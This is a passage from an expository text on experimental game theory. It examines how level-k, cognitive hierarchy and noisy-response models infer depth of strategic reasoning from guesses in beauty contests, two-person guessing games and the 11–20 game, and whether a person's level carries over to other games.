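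The cognitive hierarchy model gives a third answer. A Poisson distribution with Camerer and colleagues' τ of 1.1 for the Bonn students puts 33 percent of them (e^(−1.1)) at level 0. Depending on the method, then, the proportion of these students who did no strategic thinking is an eighth, more than a quarter, or a third.

The higher figures probably overstate the share of level-0 players. In both models that produce them, level 0 is the starting point for everyone else's reasoning and also the category for any guess the other levels can't explain. A student who wrote 90 to spoil the game, or who misread the rules, therefore counts as level 0 alongside someone who picked at random. Crawford and colleagues report that when analysts give the higher levels their own error term, the estimated share of level-0 players is usually small or zero.

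### How the list of types changes the answer

Likelihood methods can also sort players only into the types on the analyst's list. Two studies by Stahl and Wilson show how much the list matters. Stahl and Wilson had people play ten or twelve different games, each with three choices per player, and assigned each person to the type that best explained that person's choices across all the games.

Their 1994 list contained level 0, level 1, level 2 and a "naive Nash" type who plays the equilibrium with some errors. According to a summary by Crawford and colleagues, 35 of the 40 participants fitted one type with a probability of at least 90 percent: 18 were level 2, nine were naive Nash and eight were level 1.

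In 1995 Stahl and Wilson ran a very similar experiment with new participants and a longer list of types, including a new "worldly" type who best responds to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. This time 38 of the 40 participants fitted one type. Seventeen were worldly, nine were at level 1, six were at level 0 and five were naive Nash. Only one was at level 2, which had been the most common type in the first study.

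Differences between the participants may explain part of this, but the obvious reading is that people classified as level 2 from a short list of types are classified as worldly from a longer one. Crawford and colleagues suspect that the worldly type overfits, because its mixture is estimated from the data, which gives it extra freedom to match people's choices. With either list, a good fit to level 2 shows only that level 2 fit better than the other types on the list.

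### Choosing where level 0 starts

The number of steps also depends on the starting point. A guess of 33.3 is one step from 50 but two steps from 75. If a player starts from 33 because she expects that to be the popular answer, then 22 is her first step, though it would be counted as her second from 50.

The five guesses in the *Financial Times* example average 30. A reader who assumed that unreflective entrants would guess like this would reach 20 in one step, whereas the usual count, which starts from 50, puts 20 near level 2.

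The peaks at 33 and 22 in the newspaper contests support the assumption that reasoning in the guessing game starts at 50. But Crawford and colleagues note that when Ho, Camerer and Weigelt estimated the mean of level 0 from the data in Nagel's games, it differed significantly from the mean of a uniform random pick.

An experiment by Konrad Burchardi and Stefan Penczynski, which Crawford and colleagues also describe, provides more direct evidence. Teams of two played one of Nagel's games and exchanged messages about which number to choose. If the two could not agree, one of their proposals was picked at random, so each player had a reason to explain her number to her partner. More than half of the players started from some kind of level 0, usually a random pick. They then mostly reasoned upwards one level at a time, as level-k assumes, and did not form mixtures as in the cognitive hierarchy.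 But the starting point differed from person to person, which models with a single level 0 for everyone cannot represent.

Level-0 behaviour is harder to specify in other games. When some options have labels that stand out, Crawford and colleagues assume that level-0 players favour those options. When players can send messages, Crawford and colleagues assume that level-0 players tell the truth and believe what they are told. Both assumptions are reasonable, but they leave the analyst free to choose the starting point after looking at the behaviour the model is meant to explain.

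### Two ways to reach 22

Even with 50 as the agreed starting point, a guess of 22.2 fits two different ways of thinking. In one, a level-2 player expects the others to guess 33.3, which is two-thirds of 50, and takes two-thirds of that.

Another player might begin with dominance. She rules out everything above 66.7, has no view about where in the remaining range the others will land, and so expects an average of 33.3, the middle of it. Two-thirds of that is also 22.2. In general, a player who removes k rounds of dominated numbers and then best responds to the middle of what is left chooses

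½ × 100pᵏ × p = 50 × pᵏ⁺¹,

which is exactly the guess of a player at level k + 1. The formulas agree for every p below 1, so changing p doesn't help. Nagel's comparison of sequences starting at 50 and at 100 doesn't settle the matter either. It counts against people who remove dominated numbers and then pick the highest one left, but not against people who pick from the middle.

A player using the first rule imagines what somebody would do and responds to it, while a player using the second works out what nobody would do. The second approach is closer to how game theorists analyse the game.

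*Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games* (Costa-Gomes and Crawford, 2006) presents a set of games designed so that different decision rules lead to different guesses. Each player has their own range of allowed guesses and their own target, which is a multiple of their partner's guess. Players earn more the closer they get to their target. This avoids the problem with the usual two-player game, which is trivial because the lower number always wins.

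In one of the games, a player may choose between 100 and 900 and aims for half of her partner's guess. The partner may choose between 100 and 500 and aims for one and a half times hers. Her choice then depends on how she reasons:

| Rule | What she expects of her partner | Her guess |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | A random pick between 100 and 500, with an average of 300 | 150 |
| Level 2 | 1.5 times 500, the middle of her own range, cut back to his limit of 500 | 250 |
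| Level 3 | 1.5 times her level-1 guess of 150, which is 225 | 112.5 |
| One round of dominance | Nothing below 150, since she can't go below 100, so 325 on average | 162.5 |
| Two rounds of dominance | Also nothing above 375, since she won't go above 250, so 262.5 on average | 131.25 |
| Equilibrium | 150 | 100, her lowest allowed number |

Eighty-eight students played 16 such games with changing partners and learned no results until the end. A single guess of 250 could be a coincidence, but a student who repeatedly picks the level-2 number from several hundred possible ones is very unlikely to be doing so by accident.

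Forty-three of the 88 students matched one rule to within half a point in at least seven of the 16 games. Twenty followed level 1, twelve level 2, three level 3 and eight the equilibrium, and none followed either dominance rule. Three students matched their rule in all 16 games, one at level 1 and two at level 2. Costa-Gomes and Crawford argue that confusion, spite or dislike of risk cannot explain the choices of the 35 level-k students, because these would be unlikely to produce a level-k player's exact numbers game after game.

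They also recorded how most of the students gathered information. Boxes on the screen hid the ranges and targets, and a student could open them as often as she liked, but only one at a time. A level-1 player needs her partner's range and her own target. A level-2 player must first work out her partner's guess, so she also needs her own range and his target. Someone who uses dominance has to compare individual limits. For instance, she might multiply her own lower limit by her partner's target to see which of his guesses she can rule out, which requires opening those two boxes one after the other.

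Using the search data where they had it, Costa-Gomes and Crawford could classify 55 of the 88 students: 29 at level 1, 14 at level 2, one at level 3, ten as equilibrium players and one who best responded to what the other students actually did. Again, nobody used dominance. In a separate treatment, they trained students in particular rules and paid them to follow those rules. Crawford and colleagues report that, of 19 students who had learned the one-round dominance rule and passed a test on it, seven still made level-2 guesses.

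So when the two rules lead to different numbers, people who follow either one follow level-k. That makes level-k the better guess about why someone wrote 22 in Nagel's game too, though we can't tell from this how any particular player reasoned.

The other 33 students' guesses did not reliably fit any rule. To check whether their list of rules had left out a common way of thinking, Costa-Gomes and Crawford treated each student's 16 guesses as a rule and looked for other students who followed it. They found only a few small clusters, and suspect it will be hard to explain the unclassified students' guesses better than a model of random choice does.

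The experiment also fails to separate level-k from the cognitive hierarchy model. Payments fall with distance from the target in such a way that a player facing a mixture of types does best by responding to the middle one. So when τ = 1.5, levels 2 and 3 of the cognitive hierarchy both guess the same as a level-2 player in the level-k model. Crawford and colleagues think the search records support level-k, because a cognitive hierarchy player would need to look up more than most students did.

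### Noise in place of levels

Some economists doubt that players come in levels at all. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey proposed in 1995, everybody makes mistakes, but costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. In the usual version, the probability of choosing a number x is proportional to

e^(λ × expected payoff of x).

When λ is 0, players are equally likely to choose any number, and as λ grows, play approaches the Nash equilibrium. Each player's expected payoff accounts for the other players' mistakes, and everyone has correct beliefs about how often those mistakes occur.

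In the guessing game, other people's mistakes keep the average above 0, so even a player who fully understands the game has a reason to guess a positive number. A guess of 15 or 20 can therefore come from someone with no limit on how many steps they can reason through.

Crawford and colleagues object that such an equilibrium is harder to find than the ordinary one, since a player has to work out a self-consistent distribution of choices. They also cite a result by Philip Haile and colleagues that, if the distribution of mistakes can be chosen freely, the model can fit any data set with one observation per player and game, such as first-round guesses. With reasonable restrictions on the mistakes, such as requiring better choices to be more frequent, the model again rules out some data.

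*Noisy introspection*, which Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt proposed in 2004, drops the requirement that beliefs be correct. A player responds with some noise to what she thinks the others will do. That belief depends on what she thinks they expect, and so on, with more noise at each layer until the most distant layers are pure guesswork. Because the reasoning becomes vaguer without ever reaching a last step, nobody has a level in the level-k sense.

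Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2018), in *Noisy Introspection in the 11–20 Game*, tested four models on a game in which two players each ask for an amount between 11 and 20. Both receive what they ask for, and a player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets a bonus. The basic version produced the familiar levels from 0 to 3. But when the researchers used the models fitted to that version to predict five similar games, the best predictions came from models in which players expect each other to make mistakes, including noisy introspection. Predicting new games is a harder test than fitting old ones, because the models haven't been adjusted to the new data.

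*Strategic reasoning in p-beauty contests* (Breitmoser, 2012) compared the two approaches on six data sets from the guessing game. Mixtures of quantal response equilibrium and noisy introspection described the choices better than mixtures of level-k types. Breitmoser argues that they also capture the players whom other researchers place at levels 2 to 4. But models with smooth noise do not easily explain the newspaper contests, where 33 and 22 were far more popular than the numbers around them and many readers wrote out the calculation that led there. Some players probably count steps and others don't, in which case either kind of model will misdescribe part of the group.

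### Is the expected target the best guess?

Breitmoser also questions the derivation of 33.3, 22.2 and 14.8. It is based on the assumption that a level-k player's best response is to guess the target they expect, which is not generally true when the closest guess takes the whole prize.

Suppose a player in a large group thinks there is a 60 percent chance that everyone else will say 30 and a 40 percent chance that they will all say 90. The target will be about 20 in the first case and about 60 in the second, so on average she expects it to be 36. If she says 36, she wins only in the second case, because in the first case 30 is closer to the target. If she says 25, she wins only in the first case. Moving away from the expected target therefore raises her chance of winning from 40 to 60 percent.

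Even a player who is certain what the others will guess has a wide range of best responses. If she is sure that everybody else will say 50, she expects to win the full prize with either 20 or 33, yet the formula puts 20 at level 2 and 33 at level 1. The sequence 33.3, 22.2, 14.8 therefore depends on the further assumption that people aim for the target itself, even when a guess further away would also win. Many probably do, since the instructions are to get as close as possible, but this is an assumption about habits and doesn't follow from best response.

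Breitmoser (2010) modelled the repeated best responses exactly in an earlier working paper, *Hierarchical Reasoning versus Iterated Reasoning in p-Beauty Contest Guessing Games*. This made the fit considerably worse, and equilibrium players, who are rare by every other count of laboratory guesses, dominated the populations. Breitmoser concludes that levels of reasoning cannot be measured independently of the model used to infer them.

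The objection has less force against Costa-Gomes and Crawford, because their players earned more for every point closer to the target. A player who expects her partner to pick at random from a range does best by guessing her target multiplier times the midpoint of that range, or her nearest limit if that number falls outside her limits. The level-k guesses in their games are therefore best responses, which is a further reason to trust a level estimated from 16 of those games over one estimated from a single guess in Nagel's.

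## Whether a high guess shows shallow thinking or doubt about others

Suppose three people in a large group each write 33 when p = 2/3. Ann expects the others to average 50, takes two-thirds of that and can't take the reasoning any further. Ben understands that repeating this reasoning leads to 0, but he thinks most people will pick more or less at random, so he also takes two-thirds of 50. Carla has misread the task as working out two-thirds of the middle of the range, and hasn't noticed that the other players' numbers matter.

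Nagel's intervals and the level-k formula put all three at level 1. Ann guesses as she does because she can't reason further, Ben because of what he believes about the other players, and Carla because she misunderstands the game.

A single guess in a large group can't be used to distinguish shallow thinking from doubt about others, because the best guess depends on what the others do. Any number up to 66.7 makes sense given some expectation about the others. Changing p doesn't help, since all three would write 25 with p = 1/2, and a larger sample only gives a better estimate of how many people write 33. Grosskopf and Nagel point out that a player who can think only three steps ahead looks the same as a fully rational player who expects opponents to think two. Ben may even trust the others to reason well but suspect that they don't trust each other.

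People like Ben exist, since many of the newspaper readers who explained the reasoning that leads to 0 still entered a higher number. But people are more likely to write in when they have worked something out, so the comments are a poor guide to how common players like Ben are. A better way to find out is to change the game so that Ann, Ben and Carla would no longer all give the same answer.

### Two players

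With only two players, the lower number always wins, so 0 is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Ben no longer has a reason to choose anything else, but Ann and Carla may well choose as they did before.

Grosskopf and Nagel tested this on first-year students in Barcelona with no training in game theory. In three versions of the experiment, 132 students first played ten rounds in fixed pairs. The prize for each round was 100 pesetas (about $0.64) or, in later sessions, one euro. In the first round, 13 of the 132 chose 0 and 28 chose a number above 50. In a fourth version, 36 students started in groups of 18. Their first guesses did not differ significantly from those of students who started in pairs, although the difference came close (p = 0.094).

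Grosskopf and Nagel (2008), in *The two-person beauty contest*, report that a large majority chose a number above 0 even in a more sophisticated group, economic researchers at conferences. Most of them presumably knew what a dominant strategy was, so it seems more likely that they didn't look for one than that they couldn't have understood it.

The three versions that began with pairs differed in what the students learned after each round:

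| Information after each round | Students | Chose 0 in round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Partner's number, the target and own winnings | 34 | 74% |
| Own winnings only | 46 | 26% |
| Nothing | 52 | 25% |

Seeing the partner's number helped a lot, but few students used it to solve the game at once. In 93 of 124 cases, a student who had just lost and seen the winning number chose a lower number than before. In 48 of those cases, the new number was still higher than the previous winning number. Only 18 losers went straight to 0, and 12 of them were copying a partner who had already chosen it. One student wrote in round 7 that the lower number always wins and that 0 is the lowest possible. That student's partner chose 0 three rounds later, explaining that the other player kept winning with it and it seemed worth a try. In another version, where students learned only whether they had won each round,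 one student chose 17 in the last round because it was the date of a day that was special to them.

After ten rounds in pairs, the students played the usual game in a large group. Students who understood that 0 is safe against one opponent but risky against seventeen should now have chosen a higher number, and those who had received full information did raise their numbers. But this increase is weak evidence for doubt about others, because the students who played in the opposite order also raised their numbers when they moved from the group to pairs, where a higher number can only hurt. Grosskopf and Nagel therefore attribute most of the increase to a restart effect, in which people begin any new game with higher numbers.

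Some students' choices do fit Ben's reasoning. Eight of the 34 students with full information chose 0 in the pair and then a positive number in the group, and six of the 36 who played in the opposite order chose a positive number in the group and then 0 in the pair. By this rough measure, about a fifth of the students behaved as if they understood the game and doubted the others.

Grosskopf and Nagel conclude that positive guesses in large groups come mostly from players' own limits rather than from doubts about other people's. I think this evidence supports a weaker claim, because finding 0 in the two-player game takes a different skill from reasoning further in the large-group game. A player in a pair has to notice that the target always lies below the midpoint of the two numbers, whereas a player in a large group who has reached 33 only has to repeat a calculation to get to 22. The students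 in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's games often computed best responses exactly but never seemed to use dominance, so a person can be good at the first without attempting the second.

### The same game in a familiar form

Some players may not have understood the game. Eileen Chou, Margaret McConnell, Rosemarie Nagel and Charles Plott tested this in 2009 by giving people the two-player game with different instructions and with hints. When they turned it into a simple game with the same structure and a familiar setting, people chose the dominant option. *A diagnosis on the relationship between equilibrium play, stated beliefs, and best responses* (Bosch-Rosa and Meissner, 2017) describes Chou and her colleagues' explanation as a lack of "game form recognition", meaning that players did not see how their choices led to outcomes and payoffs. Someone like Carla is in effect playing a different game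 from the one the experimenter has in mind, so her number is not evidence of how she reasons in the intended game.

The result rules out the most pessimistic interpretation of the two-player experiments, that people can't recognise a dominant option. It is less clear how many of the original mistakes came from misreading the instructions. The hard part of the two-player game is working out that "closest to two-thirds of the average" means "the lower number wins". A familiar setting that makes this obvious helps Carla, but it also helps someone who understood the instructions and couldn't work that out.

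### Playing against oneself

Bosch-Rosa and Meissner removed the opponent. Eighty participants in Berlin, mostly undergraduates, each picked two numbers between 0 and 100, and the target was two-thirds of the average of their own two numbers. For each number, they earned one euro minus five cents for every point between it and the target. A participant who picked 33 twice would have a target of 22, miss it by 11 points each time, and earn 90 cents in total. One who picked 0 twice would hit the target both times and earn the full two euros.

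Participants in this task don't have to predict anyone else, so doubt about others can play no part. Only 25 of the 80 chose two 0s, and another five chose two numbers below 2. The other 50, more than 60 percent, did not get close to the solution.

Their mistakes could still come from weak reasoning or from misreading the rules. Results from two other tests suggest that reasoning played a part. Participants who solved the task tended to do better on Raven's matrices, a standard test of completing visual patterns, and in Race-to-60. In that game, the player and a computer take turns adding a number from 1 to 10 to a running total, and whoever reaches 60 wins. The player moves first and can always win by working backwards from 60, but the median participant won only one round out of six.

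The participants then played against a partner, and earned more the closer they came to the target. Under this payment rule, the best reply is half the number a player expects the partner to choose, so 0 is no longer dominant. Of the 25 who had solved the one-player task, 24 chose 0 anyway. A number around 9 would have earned the most against the choices people made. These players understood the game but did not allow enough for others who didn't, which is the opposite of what Ben does. They had just earned two euros with a pair of 0s, which may have encouraged them to repeat the answer. The practice seems to have affected everybody, since the median choice against a partner was 2, far lower than first-time players usually choose.

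Bosch-Rosa and Meissner also paid the participants to predict how the other 19 people in their session had chosen. Those who had done better in the one-player task made more accurate predictions, and their own choices were closer to the best reply to those predictions. This makes it hard to separate the effect of understanding the game from the effect of beliefs about others, because a player who doesn't know that the numbers should fall has little chance of predicting how low other people will go.

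### Stronger and weaker opponents

Another approach is to keep the game the same and change the opponents. In *Beliefs and endogenous cognitive levels*, Agranov, Potamites and colleagues (2012) had undergraduates play the 2/3 game in groups of eight for a $10 prize. One set of students played each other. Another set played against seven economics graduate students, who had training in such games and had made their choices a few days earlier. The rest played against seven computers that picked numbers at random, and they knew this from the instructions.

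| Opponents | Students | Median guess | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other undergraduates | 91 | 33 | 25% | 18% | 8% | 0% |
| Graduate students | 99 | 27 | 20% | 20% | 5% | 10% |
| Random computers | 85 | 33 | 49% | – | – | – |

Against the computers, a player who allows for her own effect on the average should guess 31.8 to hit the expected target. Further steps of reasoning don't help, because the computers aren't reasoning about anybody. Ann and Ben should therefore both guess about 32, and 49 percent of the students did choose a number from 30 to 37. Against the graduate students, a tenth of the undergraduates chose a number below 1, which nobody did against other undergraduates. But the overall shift was modest, and the difference in medians between these two groups of undergraduates was not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.078).

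Agranov and colleagues seem too harsh in concluding that the other half of the students who faced computers could not take even one step of reasoning. In their data, the 43 students outside the 30–37 range averaged about 35.5, while random guesses across the whole range would average about 50. Some of these students probably saw that a lowish number was best but got the calculation wrong. Others may have misread the rules, and telling them about the computers would not have fixed that.

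Comparing different students also can't show whether any one person would change her guess. To test this, Agranov and colleagues gave another 54 students a sheet with eight decisions. The first was against seven computers, the next against six computers and one graduate student, and so on until all seven opponents were graduate students. One of the eight decisions, drawn at random, counted for money.

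Twenty-three of the 54 students lowered their guesses, and never raised them, as graduate students replaced computers among their opponents. Their guesses averaged 34.3 against seven computers and 16.2 against seven graduate students. A guess of 16.2 is about right for someone who expects the graduate students to average 25. These 23 would count as level 1 in the first row of the sheet and roughly level 3 in the last, although they filled in the two rows only a few minutes apart and got no feedback in between.

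The guesses of another 24 students moved up and down without any pattern and averaged between 42 and 47 in every row. Five students each gave the same number throughout, and their numbers averaged 31.6. These five look most like Ann, since they gave about the right answer for random opponents and did not go lower for trained ones. Two other students raised their guesses. So most of the students who started near a one-step answer could go lower when they had a reason to.

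Listing opponents on a sheet in order of sophistication hints that the answers should change in order too. Agranov and colleagues reply that nearly half the students didn't follow any such order. That shows the hint was not enough for everybody, though it may have helped some of the 23. The separate groups of students, who each saw only one kind of opponent, got no such hint, and their guesses moved in the same direction, though by less.

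The experiment is hard to fit into level-k models, in which players never consider that somebody might reason further than they do. The models don't specify what an undergraduate who usually reasons two steps believes about a graduate student who reasons more. Agranov and colleagues fill this gap by assuming that undergraduates place the graduates exactly one level above themselves. A level-2 undergraduate, who would normally guess 22, then expects the graduates to guess about 15 and so guesses about 10. This takes only one more calculation than she is already assumed to manage, but it means that her level no longer limits how low she can guess.

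### What chess players expected of each other

Chess players know each other's strength unusually well because ratings are public. After the online contest described earlier, Bühren and Frank told the players the target and invited them to guess what it had been among players of different ratings. According to Agranov and colleagues, the guesses fell only slightly as the rating rose.

Agranov and colleagues object that these players had already taken part in the game and were not randomly assigned to opponents of different strength. The players were also predicting past results rather than making a new choice against stronger rivals. But the players' expectations were sensible, because grandmasters had guessed no lower than everybody else. A chess player who guesses 33 against grandmasters may be right to doubt that they will guess close to 0.

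### Larger rewards and more time

A player may stop reasoning because another step doesn't seem worth the effort. Alaoui and Penta (2014) model this in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, where players act as if they weigh the effort of thinking further against the benefit. The effort depends on how good they are at this kind of reasoning, and the benefit depends on the game's payoffs. Together these determine a player's own depth of reasoning, which Alaoui and Penta distinguish from her belief about how far her opponent can reason.

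In level-k terms, the level a player shows is roughly the smaller of her own depth of reasoning and one more than the depth she expects of her opponent. A player who can reason four steps plays at level 2 if she thinks her opponent stops after one, and at level 4 if she thinks her opponent reasons as deeply as she does. A player who can reason only two steps plays at level 2 in both cases.

The model implies that a larger prize can change a person's level. *Level K Thinking*, a set of lecture slides (Dean, 2017), summarises Alaoui and Penta's experiment as finding that people changed their level of play with the incentives. This counts against treating a level as a fixed trait, but it does not by itself show that people thought harder, because a player who sees the prize go up for everyone may also expect the others to think harder. To separate these effects, an experimenter would have to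 raise the reward for one player only, or control what players know about each other's rewards.

A player's guess can also depend on how long they have to think. In a related experiment, Marina Agranov, Andrew Caplin and Chloe Tergiman recorded players' provisional choices during the first three minutes after learning the rules. The average choice fell over that time. The players got no news about their opponents, so the fall must have come from their own thinking, whether about the game or about what others would make of it. The same person's guess can therefore indicate a different level after thirty seconds than after three minutes. However, almost 60 percent of the players seemed to choose at random, and the extra time made little difference to them.

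### What team-mates tell each other

Experimenters can also ask players for their reasons. In the team experiment by Burchardi and Penczynski, research assistants read the messages partners had sent each other and assigned each message a level, using level 0 only when it contained no strategic reasoning. Agranov and colleagues report that about a third of the players were classified as level 0, compared with the half who missed the right range against random computers. The difference fits the suspicion that some of those who missed it could reason strategically but made mistakes.

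*Persuasion* (2015) uses the same design to examine how players responded to their partner's message. Eighty-four people, mostly undergraduates at Royal Holloway in London, played the 2/3 game in teams of two for a team prize of £20. Each player proposed a number and wrote one message to justify it. The partners exchanged proposals and messages simultaneously, and each then chose a final number. The computer picked one of the two final numbers as the team's entry. Because there was only one exchange, any change from a player's proposal to their final number could be traced to the partner's message.

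Players who reasoned at a low level often changed their number after reading a more sophisticated argument, and did so more than sophisticated players who read a simpler one. Someone who moves from 33 to 22 after her partner explains the next step could evidently follow it but hadn't thought of it herself. Ann may often fail to see further for the same reason, and a sentence from somebody else would be enough to help her do so.

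Some sophisticated players also moved towards a less sophisticated partner's number when it surprised them. The message gave them an example of how other people in the room might be thinking, so they adjusted their expectations of the opposing teams. They learned nothing new about how to solve the game, and changed their guesses for the same reason as Ben.

Messages are imperfect evidence of how players reason. A player who has reasoned down to 0 and back up to 20 may tell her partner only that the others will probably say 30. So a message that stops after two steps doesn't show that the writer couldn't have taken a third, unless it also explains why she stopped. Having to write an explanation may also make people think more carefully than they would alone.

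### What a guess can identify

Grosskopf and Nagel stress the players' own limits, while Agranov and colleagues stress players' beliefs about others. Both results can hold if many people can respond to the number they expect from others, but few look for a guess that is best whatever others do. People who can do the first but don't do the second will fail to choose 0 in the two-player game and still guess lower against graduate students.

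A guess therefore depends on ability, beliefs about the other players and understanding of the game, and the weight of each varies with the design. When the opponents are computers that pick at random, everybody has the same information about them, so differences between guesses mostly reflect ability and understanding. When game theorists play each other, nearly all of them can find the solution, so a guess of 15 reflects what they think of their colleagues more than their ability. In a first-round classroom game among strangers, all three factors can vary from player to player, so we can't tell from a guess of 33 which of them kept it from being lower.

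## Whether a person's level carries over to other games

Experimenters often speak of "a level-2 player", as if the level were a trait of the person rather than a description of one guess. If it is a trait, someone who reasons two steps in Nagel's game should reason about as far in a different one, and a brief round of guessing would measure something lasting about her.

On the strict version of this idea, a person has the same level in every game. A looser version lets levels vary with the difficulty of the game but keeps the ranking of people, so anyone who reasons further than another person in one game also does so in the others. The loosest version requires only that each game show similar shares of level 1, level 2 and so on, even if different people make up those shares. That would be enough to predict average behaviour in a new game, but a test of individual ability needs at least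 the ranking to hold.

### Two families of games

Georganas, Healy and Weber (2014), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, tested these versions on 116 students at Ohio State University. Each student played ten games without learning any results. Four were "undercutting games", which the researchers designed to bring out level-k reasoning, and six were two-person guessing games of the kind Costa-Gomes and Crawford used.

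In one undercutting game, two players each pick a whole number from 1 to 7 and can see every payoff in a table. If the other player's number is 4 or lower, a player wins $10 from them by picking exactly one less. Picking 4 also wins against 5, 6 and 7. Level 1 picks 4, the best choice against a random opponent. Each higher level picks the best choice against the level below it, so level 2 picks 3, level 3 picks 2, and all higher levels pick 1, which is also the equilibrium.

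Georganas and colleagues assigned levels with the likelihood method, where the possible types were levels 0 to 3 and an equilibrium player. They did this for each family of games as a whole and then for each game separately.

| Comparison | Same level in both | Expected by chance | Pairs whose ranking held | Pairs whose ranking reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undercutting games with guessing games | 27.3% | 29.4% | 22.7% | 25.0% |
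| One undercutting game with another | 57.6% | 26.3% | 45.3% | 13.2% |
| One guessing game with another | 34.7% | 31.1% | 22.2% | 19.9% |

"Expected by chance" is the figure that would result if students' levels in the two games were unrelated. The last two columns compare all pairs of students except those who tied in either game.

A student's level in one family of games did not help predict her level in the other. Of the 31 students at level 2 in the undercutting games, five were at level 2 in the guessing games and 16 were at level 1. The ranking of students by level did not carry over either, since slightly more pairs of students switched order between the two families than kept it.

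Students' levels were fairly stable within the undercutting games, but these games are closely related. One differs from another only by merging three dominated options into one. Within the guessing games, even the overall distribution of levels changed from game to game. The share of students at level 0 ranged from under 1 percent in one game to 43 percent in another, and the share at level 1 ranged from 37 to 71 percent.

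Georganas and colleagues conclude that people have several ways of choosing and that how a game is presented affects which one they use. A small table of payoffs encourages players to look for the best reply to each number, while a guessing game with limits and multipliers may not. *On the persistence of strategic sophistication* (Georganas, Healy and Weber, 2015), another version of the study, reports a result that fits this view. When the researchers changed the payoffs of a guessing game so that it had a dominant choice, very few students picked it and overall behaviour hardly changed, although anyone working out best replies should have noticed the dominant choice.

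Levels may have failed to carry over between families of games simply because the guessing games measured them badly. A student's level in one guessing game barely predicted her level in the next, so it could hardly have predicted her level in a different kind of game. Part of the problem is how Georganas and colleagues assigned levels. They point out that the level-1 curve is wide and flat, so their method tends to put even random guesses at level 1.

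Only 14 percent of the guesses in Ohio matched the exact prediction of some level, compared with 49 percent in Costa-Gomes and Crawford's data. Levels were also somewhat steadier in those data, with 42 percent agreement from one game to another. Costa-Gomes and Crawford had given their students longer instructions and a test on calculating best replies, which may have reduced confusion or taught some students to reason as the model assumes.

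### Quizzes and stronger opponents

Before the games, the Ohio students took five short tests: ten IQ questions, a digit-memory test, the Cognitive Reflection Test (three questions whose obvious answers are wrong), a test of recognizing emotions from photographs of eyes, and a bidding problem that doesn't depend on anyone else's reasoning. If a person's level measures strategic ability, some of these test scores should predict it.

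The test scores mostly did not differ between levels. In the undercutting games, only the eye test separated the levels, with lower scores at levels 0 and 1. In the guessing games, only the Cognitive Reflection Test did, and level-2 players scored highest, above level-3 and equilibrium players. Because most students were at level 1, level 2 earned the most money, so this result makes sense if the test picks out people who make good choices. But with five tests and two families of games, one or two such results could be due to chance.

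The students also made separate choices against a random opponent, the person with the highest total quiz score and the person with the lowest. Their levels were higher against the top scorer than against the bottom scorer in the undercutting games, but the opponent made no detectable difference in the guessing games. Neither quiz scores nor a student's own level predicted who would adjust to the opponent. Those who played the equilibrium in the undercutting games changed least, and Georganas and colleagues suspect that many of them would play it against anybody.

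### A cleaner measure

Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein designed the 11–20 money request game, described earlier, to make players' levels easier to identify. In their version, players ask for an amount in shekels and get a bonus of 20 for asking for exactly one less than the other player. According to *General Social Agents* (2025), a level-0 player asks for 20, a level-1 player for 19, a level-2 player for 18, and so on down to 11.

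The starting point of 20 is less arbitrary than 50 in the guessing game, because 20 is the obvious request for anyone who ignores the other player. It also matters less, because the level 1 request is 19 whether the other player is expected to ask for 20 or to pick at random. Against a random pick, asking for 19 earns 19 plus a one-in-ten chance of 20 more, or 21 on average, while asking for 20 earns 20. The best reply is also a single number, whereas a player in Nagel's game who is sure of the others' guesses can win with a wide range of numbers.

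The game has no equilibrium in which both players settle on one number, because somebody can always undercut. In equilibrium, players randomise so that every request from 15 to 20 earns an average of 20 shekels. Asking for 19 earns 19 plus 20 times the chance that the other player asks for 20, so that chance must be 5 percent. The same calculation gives 10 percent for 19, 15 percent for 18, 20 percent for 17 and 25 percent for 16, which leaves 25 percent for 15. An equilibrium player would therefore look like someone at levels 3 to 5 most of the time, so a group that mostly asks for 18 or 19 is clearly not playing the equilibrium.

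Clearly identifying a player's level from one choice doesn't show that the level is a trait, however, because the choice still depends on what the player expects the other player to do. Georganas and colleagues also report that Arad and Rubinstein's players behaved differently in variations of the game that left the level-k predictions unchanged.

Whether a person plays strategically at all may carry over to other games, even if their exact level does not. Georganas and colleagues describe a study by De Sousa, Hollard and Terracol in which people who had played ten beauty contests without any apparent strategy were also more likely to play that way in the 11–20 game.

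### Whether level 0 carries over

A level is a number of steps from a starting point, called level 0, so it can carry over to a new game only if the starting point there is known. Hargreaves Heap, Rojo Arjona and Sugden (2014), in *How Portable Is Level-0 Behavior?*, tested whether one assumption about level 0 could cover several games. They showed 280 students rows of four or eight boxes containing words, symbols or pictures. One box in each row stood out, such as "love" next to "hate", "detest" and "dislike".

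Pairs of students played one of three games with these boxes. In the coordination game, both win if they choose the same box. In the discoordination game, both win if they choose different ones. In hide and seek, the seeker wins if the boxes match and the hider wins if they don't. The boxes differ only in their labels, so a level-0 player, who ignores the other person, should choose the same way in all three games.

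In the coordination game, more than three-quarters of choices went to the odd box. If level-k theory is right, level-0 players must favour it too, since every higher level in that game simply follows them. The choices of higher levels in the other roles then follow:

| Level | Discoordinator | Hider | Seeker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoids the odd box | Avoids it | Chooses it |
| 2 | Chooses it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
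| 3 | Avoids it | Chooses it | Avoids it |
| 4 | Chooses it | Chooses it | Chooses it |

At each of levels 1 to 3, players in one of the three roles choose the odd box, and at level 4 players in all three do. So if the mix of levels is the same in every role, the odd box should get at least a third of the choices, averaged over the roles. It actually got 21.8 percent with four boxes and 16.4 percent with eight. Allowing for errors lowers the prediction only to 31.0 and 27.6 percent.

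Hargreaves Heap and colleagues infer that level-0 players must have different starting points depending on whether they are hiding, seeking or coordinating. This is psychologically plausible, since even a thoughtless hider might avoid the box that stands out. But a starting point that depends on the aim of the game already involves some strategic thinking, which the higher levels are supposed to explain.

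Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri had earlier fitted a level-k model to hide-and-seek data. Hargreaves Heap and colleagues reply that the good fit is weak support for the model, because plausible versions of it could have matched seven of the 18 patterns the data might have shown. Crawford responds to this criticism in *"Fatal attraction" and level-k thinking in games with non-neutral frames*. The dispute does little to weaken the case for 50 as the starting point in the guessing game, but it means that an analyst has to choose a new starting point for a new game.

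### Test scores and guesses

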